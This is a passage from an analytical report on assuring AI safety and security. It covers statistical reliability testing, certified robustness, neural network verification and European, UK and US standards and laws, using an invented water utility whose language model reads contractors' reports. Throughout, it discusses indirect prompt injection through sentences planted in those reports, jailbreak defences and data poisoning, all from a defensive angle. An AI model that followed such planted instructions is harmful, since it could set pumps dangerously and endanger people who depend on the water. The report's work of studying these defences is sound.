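No formula can reduce the requirement below 4.6 billion trials without extra assumptions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser sensors for cars, explains that the number of trials needed when none fail is the minimum for any test that works whatever the distribution of the results, provided that fewer failures never weaken the evidence. One failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion trials. The trials must also be independent, and a thousand frames of one pedestrian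 crossing one road are closer to a single trial. Since gRoMA's margin of error depends on the number of photographs, a developer would need billions of different photographs, not altered copies of a few.

### A rate per image is not a rate per hour

Aviation's limit is per hour of operation, but RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the model misreads one image in a billion and each misreading counts as a failure, it will fail about once every 28,000 hours, a rate 36,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, it could misread only one image in 36 trillion.

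That is too strict for a car, which sees a pedestrian in many frames and can safely miss them in some. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through a more realistic conversion for a system that detects a sign beside a runway. The system must miss the sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations, and it confirms a sign only after enough images in a series show it.

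As an invented example, suppose the series has ten images and the model must detect the sign in at least five. If misses are independent and the model misses the sign in one image out of ten, the system will fail to confirm the sign about 1.5 times in 10,000, which is within the limit. A developer can test for a miss rate of one in ten in an afternoon. But low sun or a sticker on the sign might spoil all ten images at once. If the misses always occur together, the system will miss the sign one time in ten, the same rate as with a single image.

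### The same limits in ordinary software

Engineers met these problems long before neural networks were proposed for safety-critical control. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Repairing bugs as they appeared didn't solve the problem, because the later bugs were so rare. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

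They found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. The water utility's model also qualifies because it reads only a few reports a day, and the developer can run old ones through it around the clock. To show with 99% confidence that the model misreads fewer than 1 honest report in 10,000, the developer needs it to read about 46,000 reports without a mistake. At ten seconds each, that takes just over five days. Finding 46,000 independent reports with known correct answers is harder than running the tests.

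*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an observer's prior beliefs. If the observer starts with no opinion, a program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see the program run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger claim requires other evidence, such as the developer's track record. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because by the paper's formula a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again.

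Cheaper computing has helped since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that testers can now simulate far more hours of operation, although the testers must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the system's answers. Littlewood and Strigini also object to people citing their work as a reason to stop asking for numbers. If the evidence can't support a requirement, a regulator can refuse the system or openly accept a less demanding figure.

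### A guarantee against every small change

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Unlike RoMA's estimate, it covers changes chosen by an attacker, provided they stay within that distance.

Randomized smoothing is the most practical method for large image models. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formula for the distance within which the winning label is safe:

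r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₀ and p₁ are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, adjusted conservatively for sampling error. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With those shares and a σ of 0.5, r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Using the bell curve is better justified here than in RoMA, because the program generates the noise itself and doesn't need to assume anything about the model's scores.

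To find the distance between two images, we square the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), add the squares and take the square root. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change every value by about 3 of the usual 255 brightness steps. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same distance allows a change of less than half a step per value. A sticker that turns a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of about 87, far outside the guarantee.

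More noise increases r but makes the photograph harder to read. More copies help only up to a point. With σ at 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, r would be only about 1.9 even if the model gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

### An attacked photograph can get a certificate too

Cullen and colleagues argue that these guarantees don't establish security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and the current label may already be wrong. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of the utility's pressure gauge so that the model reads 9 bar instead of 4. If the model also reads 9 on most of the noisy copies, the system will certify that reading. Even a model that gave the same answer for every photograph would always receive a certificate.

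The utility can still draw a useful conclusion if it knows how much an attacker could have changed the photograph. Suppose the altered photograph has a certificate of 0.64 and the attacker's changes total less than that. The original is then within the certified distance, so the model would have read it as 9 too, and the attack made no difference. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker limited in this way, but someone with a sticker doesn't have to stay within the limit.

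The paper also points out that a certificate for one measure of distance may give little protection under another, as the half-step of brightness shows, and that ordinary measures don't capture rotation of an image at all. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to look for a successful attack. Cullen and colleagues worry most that operators may drop other precautions because of the word "guarantee".

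They also answer two objections. To the argument that partial protection is better than none, they reply that the benefit may disappear if it makes people complacent. To the argument that researchers write for specialists who understand the limits, they reply that the people who approve a system are often not specialists. The first reply depends on how people behave, and the paper includes no experiment showing that certificates make operators careless. If the utility keeps its limiter and its engineer, a certificate doesn't make the gauge reader worse unless the extra noise has reduced its accuracy.

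Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for an operator. The utility could therefore send every uncertified gauge reading to a person.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification uses logic instead of sampling. A program searches a stated region of inputs for one that makes the network break a rule, and it either finds one or proves that none exists. For example, the rule might be that if the network reads 4 bar from a photograph of a pressure gauge, it must not read 9 bar from any photograph within a small distance of that one.

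Many tools calculate the range of values each neuron can produce. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that doubles the first and subtracts the second must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool repeats this for every neuron until it has a range for the network's output. These ranges tend to become wider than necessary because they don't record how values depend on each other. For example, subtracting a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself always gives 0, but a calculation that uses only the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

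Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, but current tools attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose test problems included VGG16, a well-known image classifier, and a vision transformer, an image model built on the same design as language models. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

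Their rules also show how a proof can fail. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so the organisers evidently expected some false proofs. They had to specify the software that ran each network, because computers round numbers slightly differently and an input close to the boundary may break the rule on one machine but not on another. A certificate for the network's mathematical description may therefore not quite hold for the network running in the car.

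Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling. In its example, a solver can prove in one step that a program behaves safely for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of normal use. The testers then sample only the remaining 0.57%, where each trial is 176 times as informative. In some experiments the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. The utility's limiter only compares numbers, so its developer may be able to prove that no proposal above the maximum pressure gets through. That proof would hold against an attacker, whereas the sampled part assumes that inputs arrive in their normal proportions.

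### Certificates for language models

Researchers have tried the sampling methods only on small language models. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested RoMA on two versions of BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores didn't fit a bell curve even after the transformation, but the estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the exact answer.

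In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest that a tester could choose a similar disturbance for which the statistics do work, such as swapped words instead of typing errors. The tester could then issue a certificate, but it would not cover the typing errors that contractors will still make.

Randomized smoothing needs a substitute for numerical noise when the input is text, because there is no value halfway between "open the valve" and "close the valve." *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes deleting random parts of the user's text while leaving the developer's instructions intact. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents and theoretically analyzes another smoothing method, which works on commercial models whose weights are secret. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional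 Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold throughout a conversation.

All three deal with jailbreaks, where the model has to recognise that a request is harmful. Many different fragments of the request may be enough for that, so the model can still work with some words missing. Losing words matters more when a utility needs a single number, such as a pump setting, from a contractor's report. Suppose the report has 200 words, including a planted sentence of 20, and the system takes a majority vote over copies with words deleted at random. To guarantee that the planted sentence can't decide the vote, more than half the copies must contain none of its words. Each copy can then keep only about 3.4% of the report, or seven words, so most copies would be missing the number the utility needs.

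*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle images as well as text, also finds that certificates suit single components, such as the part that reads an image, when the changes they face are small. It says guarantees for how a whole model writes text and follows instructions remain "challenging". A certificate might therefore be of some value for the utility's gauge reader. Nobody has a useful definition of a small change for the model that reads the reports, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction and an attacker can plant a sentence of any length.

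## Security standards and what conformity with them shows

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will resist instructions planted in the text it reads, so most security standards for AI deal with the organisations that build and run the model. They set out what a developer must document and test, and what an operator must monitor. A water utility could meet every requirement of such a standard while its model still followed some of the instructions planted in contractors' reports.

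### Thirteen principles

In December 2025, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as EN 304 223. The standard builds on a voluntary code of practice from the UK government, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

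| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Teach staff about threats to AI. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Track and protect data, models and other assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users and affected people. |
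| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and other remedies. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely. |

Each principle has numbered provisions. Those that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations that an organisation can decline. An operator must test a system before deploying it, but using independent testers who know about AI is only a recommendation. A developer must test what it releases, but sharing the findings is also only a recommendation. The utility's developer could therefore conform without revealing how often its own red team succeeded.

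Several requirements match safeguards that the utility needs anyway. An AI system is allowed only the permissions its function requires. If the operator relies on human oversight to control a risk, somebody has to verify the technical measures that support this oversight. The utility's tests with planted dangerous proposals would provide this verification.

### Flaws the developer cannot fix

ETSI anticipated flaws like the utility's. When a developer identifies a threat that it can't resolve, it must tell the operator, who must tell the end users, in this case the duty engineers. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that the warning describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A developer could therefore arguably comply by writing "this product may be susceptible to prompt injection" in a manual.

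ETSI recommends supporting affected people during and after an incident, but the duty to disclose unresolved threats covers only users. The dialysis patients who would lose their water are not users, so they may never hear about the flaw.

Once the operator learns of the threat, ETSI requires it to base its choice of controls on several factors, including their cost and how much risk the company will tolerate. British safety law is much stricter, allowing an organisation to omit a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A utility whose board tolerates a lot of risk could therefore conform to the ETSI standard and still break British law.

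The same group of provisions includes a warning that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. Yet under principle 2, developers and operators must ensure that systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. If this requirement is read literally, hardly any language model that reads text from strangers could meet it, because adaptive attacks beat all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The two provisions are easier to reconcile if "system" includes the limiter and the shutdown switch, because the system as a whole can then withstand an attack even when the model fails.

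Similarly, developers must supply security patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they can't. This is realistic, and it means a permanent flaw doesn't by itself prevent conformity.

### What the utility could certify

ETSI's standard refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. In January 2026, WiredGov reported that ETSI was still developing it. Assessors can easily confirm that a test took place, but they need guidance to judge whether the test was good, because the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

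For some provisions, it is fairly clear what evidence the utility could produce and what an assessor couldn't conclude from it.

| Requirement | Evidence the utility could show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment | A red team's report | That a better or more patient attacker would fail |
| Restrict permissions | Settings that keep the model away from the pump controllers | That no harmful proposal lies within the permitted range |
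| Verify human oversight | Results from planted dangerous proposals | That an engineer would catch a subtler one at four in the morning |
| Pass on unresolved threats | The developer's warning and the engineers' training records | That anybody changed the design because of it |
| Choose controls by cost and risk tolerance | A signed decision by the board | That the patients would find the risk tolerable |
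| Record the sources of public training data | A list of web pages and dates | That none of the pages was poisoned |

ETSI acknowledges, regarding the last row, that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The records help an investigator find out whether a model was trained on a source later found to be bad.

A certificate based on such evidence could still help the utility reject the worst suppliers, because a developer that can't produce a threat model, an inventory or a test report probably hasn't thought much about attackers. It would help less in choosing between two suppliers that can both produce these documents.

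### Checking the work or checking the water

Water companies must meet both kinds of standard. Some govern a process, such as flushing a pipe before returning it to service, and others govern a result, such as keeping lead in tap water below a limit. An inspector can check the lead limit by testing a sample, without knowing anything about how the company works.

ETSI's standard mostly governs processes. A standard for results might require that attackers succeed against the utility's model in no more than 1% of scenarios, with 15 attempts at each. That would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it would need a fixed set of attacks, which developers could train against and attackers could avoid. Tests for lead don't have this problem, because lead doesn't change in response to the test.

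The best available tests are therefore of equipment outside the model. An assessor can send the limiter a million proposals above the maximum pressure and require it to reject every one, or cut the power to the main pump and time how long the hospital's standby pump takes to start. These tests stay valid when somebody invents a better planted sentence. A useful standard for the utility would combine them with process requirements for the model and state which of the two a certificate covers.

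### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, combines process and result in a different way. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after this summer's changes. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to identify the risks and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand.

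Under the Act, as in Levy and Perl's proposal, the threshold is set before the test. Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to set it, but the Act leaves it to the developer and requires only that it suit the system's purpose.

Article 9 of the AI Act looks stricter than ETSI's standard on the cost of safeguards. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and control those that they can't eliminate. If a limiter that adjusts to the time of day cost €200,000, an operator could decline it under ETSI's standard because its board accepts the risk. A British operator would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. The developer would have trouble declining it under the AI Act if it were feasible, although the Act also refers to "an appropriate balance" between measures, which leaves room for legal argument.

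Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The article lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but prompt injection surely counts as an input designed to cause a mistake.

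The Act doesn't require perfect resilience, and a known flaw doesn't automatically disqualify a system, but the developer has to disclose it. The instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity that the developer tested and any known circumstances that could affect that level. This is more demanding than ETSI's duty to mention the threat, because a stated level has to refer to something specific, and the utility could ask for the figures.

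### Are the pumps high-risk, and who checks?

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system in a water network counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this term to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that the change may justify treating some of their systems as not high-risk.

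The utility's developer can't credibly argue that its model merely saves electricity if a bad proposal can deprive a hospital of water. But if the limiter and the standby pump reliably prevent this, the developer could argue that a failure of the model endangers nobody. If that argument succeeded, the model would escape the rules for high-risk systems because of safeguards that those rules would have required. A sensible regulator would assess the effects of a model failure without assuming that the safeguards work, though the amended text doesn't say this explicitly.

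If the model is high-risk, the developer will probably carry out the assessment itself. Among the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, which are independent assessors designated by governments. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law. So for the pumps, the company that sells the model would define the threshold, run the test, judge the remaining risk acceptable and sign the declaration, though authorities can investigate later.

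The developer also depends on the maker of the underlying model for information. If someone turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires that company to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly said that customers may not use its system this way. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but a supplier that has ruled out such uses may refuse to sign.

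None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the utility's and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

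The exemption can discourage security upgrades. If the utility installs its model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged, it may have years before the rules apply. Replacing the model with a more robust one could count as a significant change and make the rules apply immediately. Attack success rates fell so much between models in 2026 that an operator that avoided upgrades for this reason would lose more in security than it gained by delaying compliance.

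### The standard that isn't finished

The easiest way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act is to follow a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a product made to such a standard meets the corresponding requirements. The candidate for Article 15's rules on protection against attacks is a draft, prEN 18282, published as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies.

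CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists the draft as not yet harmonised, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026.

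The standards bodies have shortened their procedure because the timetable is tight. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft AI standard can skip the usual formal vote if members respond positively to it. Their comments then wait for the next version. The bodies call this exceptional and temporary, but a standard could be published with a gap in its security requirements that a member had already found.

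According to the draft's introduction, nobody can fully eliminate the security risks of AI, and the measures don't guarantee protection "against all possible attacks". A provider that can't reasonably implement a particular technique may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft is otherwise structured like a good security plan: the provider finds the vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures to prevent, detect and respond to each type of attack, and tests those measures.

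It also fits the utility's problem better than the Act does, because it names indirect prompt injection, the type of attack in the contractor's report. But judging by the contents list, only about one of the roughly twelve pages on protective measures covers threats to generative models. The clauses on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria, will probably matter most. If developers are allowed to assume that an attacker knows nothing about the defence, they can pass with protections that an adaptive attack would beat.

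### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, appears to forbid what the AI Act permits. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces its requirement that manufacturers make such products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

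An unfixable weakness in a model seems to fit the law's plain wording, since the developer knows about it and the utility's testers exploited it under realistic conditions. But that reading would bar from the European market any software in which a language model reads text from strangers, including email assistants, coding tools and much else. It is hard to believe that legislators intended this.

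It would go too far the other way for a manufacturer to adopt NVIDIA's position that there is no vulnerability because following instructions is how the model works. The rule would then not cover the best-known method of attacking the product. It would also reward careless language, because a developer that honestly wrote "known vulnerability, no fix" in its risk assessment would have created evidence against itself, while a competitor that wrote "inherent limitation" would not.

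The most workable reading is that the requirement covers the whole product. It applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", and a weakness that an attacker can't use effectively isn't exploitable. If the developer sells the model with a limiter and a form that accepts only numbers, it can argue that a planted sentence achieves nothing. If it sells the model alone and leaves the safeguards to the customer, that argument is much weaker. This reading encourages designs that protect the pumps, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. In the utility's system, an attacker can still choose a harmful setting within the limits and hope that the engineer misses it.

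Official guidance helps a little. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) dates the final version to 27 July 2026. As Freshfields describes it, a manufacturer deciding whether to fix a known exploitable vulnerability at once should weigh its severity, ease of exploitation and potential harm against any genuine reason for a short delay. These are sensible criteria for scheduling a patch, but prompt injection has no patch. The guidance also isn't binding, so courts may have to decide the question.

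The law also doesn't cover cloud services that run independently of any product, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). It does cover a cloud service when a product can't perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for it. The law therefore applies if the utility installs the developer's software on its own computers, but may not apply if it rents the same model through a web page. Software that the utility writes purely for itself is presumably also excluded, because it never reaches the market.

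### Reporting, and how the two laws fit together

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for systems like the utility's, but its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, 2026). *Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) compares these actively exploited vulnerabilities with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that CISA catalogues in the United States.

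If a model's weakness counts as a vulnerability, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to notify authorities after the first hostile report that worked on a customer's pumps. These notifications could eventually show how often real attackers try this and succeed, a figure that most AI risk calculations lack. If manufacturers decide that the weakness is only a limitation, authorities may receive no notifications and conclude that no attacks are happening.

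A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union wrote this rule into the AI Act in July to make it more visible. Showing that the system's passwords and update system are sound is not enough, because the declaration must also cover attacks on the model. The developer must still judge the remaining risk under Article 9 of the AI Act.

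The shortcut makes the meaning of "exploitable" more important. On the strict reading, the utility's developer would violate the Cyber Resilience Act even if the residual risk were acceptable under the AI Act, because a product has to comply with both. If regulators consider the whole product, the developer could use the same evidence about limiters and testing for both laws.

### An official who accepts the risk

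The United States has no equivalent of these laws for a water utility's AI, but federal agencies have a long-established way of approving systems with known flaws. Under guidance from NIST, an agency classifies a system by the harm a breach could do, selects security controls from a catalogue, installs them and has an assessor check them. The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of uncorrected weaknesses with dates for dealing with them. The official then authorizes the system, possibly with conditions, or refuses.

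Letting an official accept a known risk suits a permanent flaw better than banning known vulnerabilities does. The official can acknowledge prompt injection and require a limiter or a restricted list of contractors. But the list of weaknesses is meant for flaws that will eventually be resolved. An agency could keep postponing the date for prompt injection by a year, but it would be better for the official to openly accept the flaw for as long as the model is in use, because someone would then have to defend that decision.

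NIST has been adapting its documents to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", selections from its existing catalogue of security controls adjusted for particular uses, such as a generative assistant, a single agent or a group of agents. An agency could give an overlay directly to its assessor. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It has also begun work on a profile for AI in critical infrastructure.

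A profile helps an organisation set priorities but has no pass mark. The utility could use all three documents to plan its security, and the overlays would probably be the most practical because they name specific controls. It wouldn't have to follow any of them, since NIST doesn't regulate water companies, and it wouldn't receive a certificate to show the hospital if it did. Sector regulators may impose their own rules.

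### How good are the frameworks?

Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure the gaps in such documents in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). They audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist by an EU expert group. They identified and rated security problems that an organisation could still have after following each document, then combined the ratings into four scores: the severity of the risks, their openness to attack, the share that the document leaves unresolved, and the underlying causes.

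"Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities" (2025) identifies 136 concerns across three AI governance frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK Information Commissioner's Office's AI and data protection risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. By the paper's count, NIST's framework fails to address 69.23% of the risks identified in it, and the UK toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scores worst on the paper's index of vulnerability to attack, at 0.51. The paper attributes the gaps mainly to poorly defined processes in ALTAI and weak implementation guidance in the other two.

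The diagnosis is believable, but the percentages are given to more decimal places than the method can support. People decided what counted as a concern, how serious it was and whether a passage dealt with it. With 136 concerns spread over three documents, a few different decisions would noticeably change the percentages. None of the three is a detailed security standard, either. The British toolkit is about protecting personal data, so it predictably leaves many attacks unaddressed. Most importantly, the audit examined only the documents, so it can't show whether companies that follow them suffer more or fewer successful attacks.

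### Does certification reduce breaches?

Cyber Essentials is a British scheme that certifies basic precautions such as firewalls, prompt updates and restricted accounts. The UK government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of the difference is probably due to the organisations themselves, because a company that gets certified may also back up its files and train its staff. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without certification, or follow the same companies before and after they are certified.

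Even so, much of the effect is plausibly real, because the scheme requires specific measures known to block common attacks. An update closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Standards for AI can't yet require anything as effective against prompt injection, so the figure can't be applied to them. It does support certifying the ordinary computers around the utility's model, where a thief with a stolen password could do as much harm as a prompt injection.

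A certified organization can still suffer a serious breach. The American retailer Target said that assessors had certified it under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within about three months, criminals had used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get in and steal the details of some 40 million cards. The case shows how little a certificate reveals about the particular route an attacker finds, and the utility could be exposed in the same way because its contractors have logins too. One case can't show that the standard was useless, though, since nobody counts the thefts it prevented.

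Good evidence of this kind will take years to appear for AI security standards, because few organisations have had time to adopt them and few attacks are known. Until then, a utility comparing two certified suppliers would learn more by asking each for its red team's results, including the attacks that worked.

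## Approval rules for industrial control, aircraft, medical devices and vehicles

Certification to an AI security standard is usually voluntary, but in some sectors a regulator must approve a product before it goes into service. Makers of aircraft displays and heart monitors, for example, need approval before their first sale. In the United States, no regulator has to approve the water utility's model. The utility must supply safe water, but it largely chooses its own software.

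### Which AI goes where in a plant

The most detailed official advice for such a utility is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries wrote. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps. The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, which divides a plant's networks into levels from the sensors up to the office.

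| Level | What is there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as the one that runs a pump | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; making recommendations to operators |
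| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office processes; analysis of plant data |

The table describes common practice and doesn't prohibit other arrangements. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. One example is the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, where a generative AI tool is used to search technical documents and doesn't control the reactor. The station's owner announced in 2024 that it was introducing the tool.

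The utility's model fits less well because it reads reports in the office, at level 4, but its proposals set pump speeds at level 1. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Pump proposals, however, have to travel into the plant. The utility could show each proposal on an office screen and have the duty engineer type the approved number into the control system. This is slower, but it leaves no connection for an intruder to use and gives the engineer another chance to question an unusual value, such as full speed at three in the morning.

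### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This is the closest they come to barring a use, although following the document is voluntary.

The agencies' stated reason is reliability, because a language model can make up plausible facts and operators may act on them. They treat prompt injection separately, as one of several cybersecurity risks. If a future model hardly ever invented a reading, that reason would be much weaker, but prompt injection would still be possible, for example through an instruction that a contractor plants in a report.

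The advice is also less strict about other kinds of learned model. One of the level 1 examples is a small model that keeps equipment in a known safe state, which is very close to safety work. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, is stricter and advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The utility's limiter would reach level 2, so replacing it with a learned model would be hard to justify.

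The agencies don't explain whether a proposal that a person must approve counts as a safety decision. One reasonable test is whether the limiter and the hospital's standby pump would still prevent injuries if the proposal were wrong and the engineer missed the error. If so, the model is making only operating decisions. Otherwise it is making safety decisions, however the utility describes the model's job. The invented utility doesn't pass this test yet, because its limits allow some harmful settings.

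### Ways to do without the model

The agencies accept that incidents are inevitable, and much of their advice is about handling them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand how poor the AI system's performance must be before they stop using it, and emergency procedures should explain how to bypass it. Staff should keep practising manual operation and check the AI system's output against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement.

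The utility could return to its old daily schedule whenever pressure at the hospital falls below a set level or engineers reject more than a few proposals in a week. An attacker could then force the utility to stop using the model by sending obviously hostile reports. If the old schedule is safe, the only harm would be some wasted electricity.

The guidance's most useful recommendation is that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This arguably covers every successful red-team attack, which is much more than ETSI's standard requires developers to disclose. The guidance is not binding, so the utility would have to write this duty into its contract with the supplier.

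The agencies' example assessment is weaker. An imaginary company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, and an attacker might want to cause one, but the success measures cover neither. A company that copied this example could approve a system without testing it against an attacker.

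### New York asks utilities what they use

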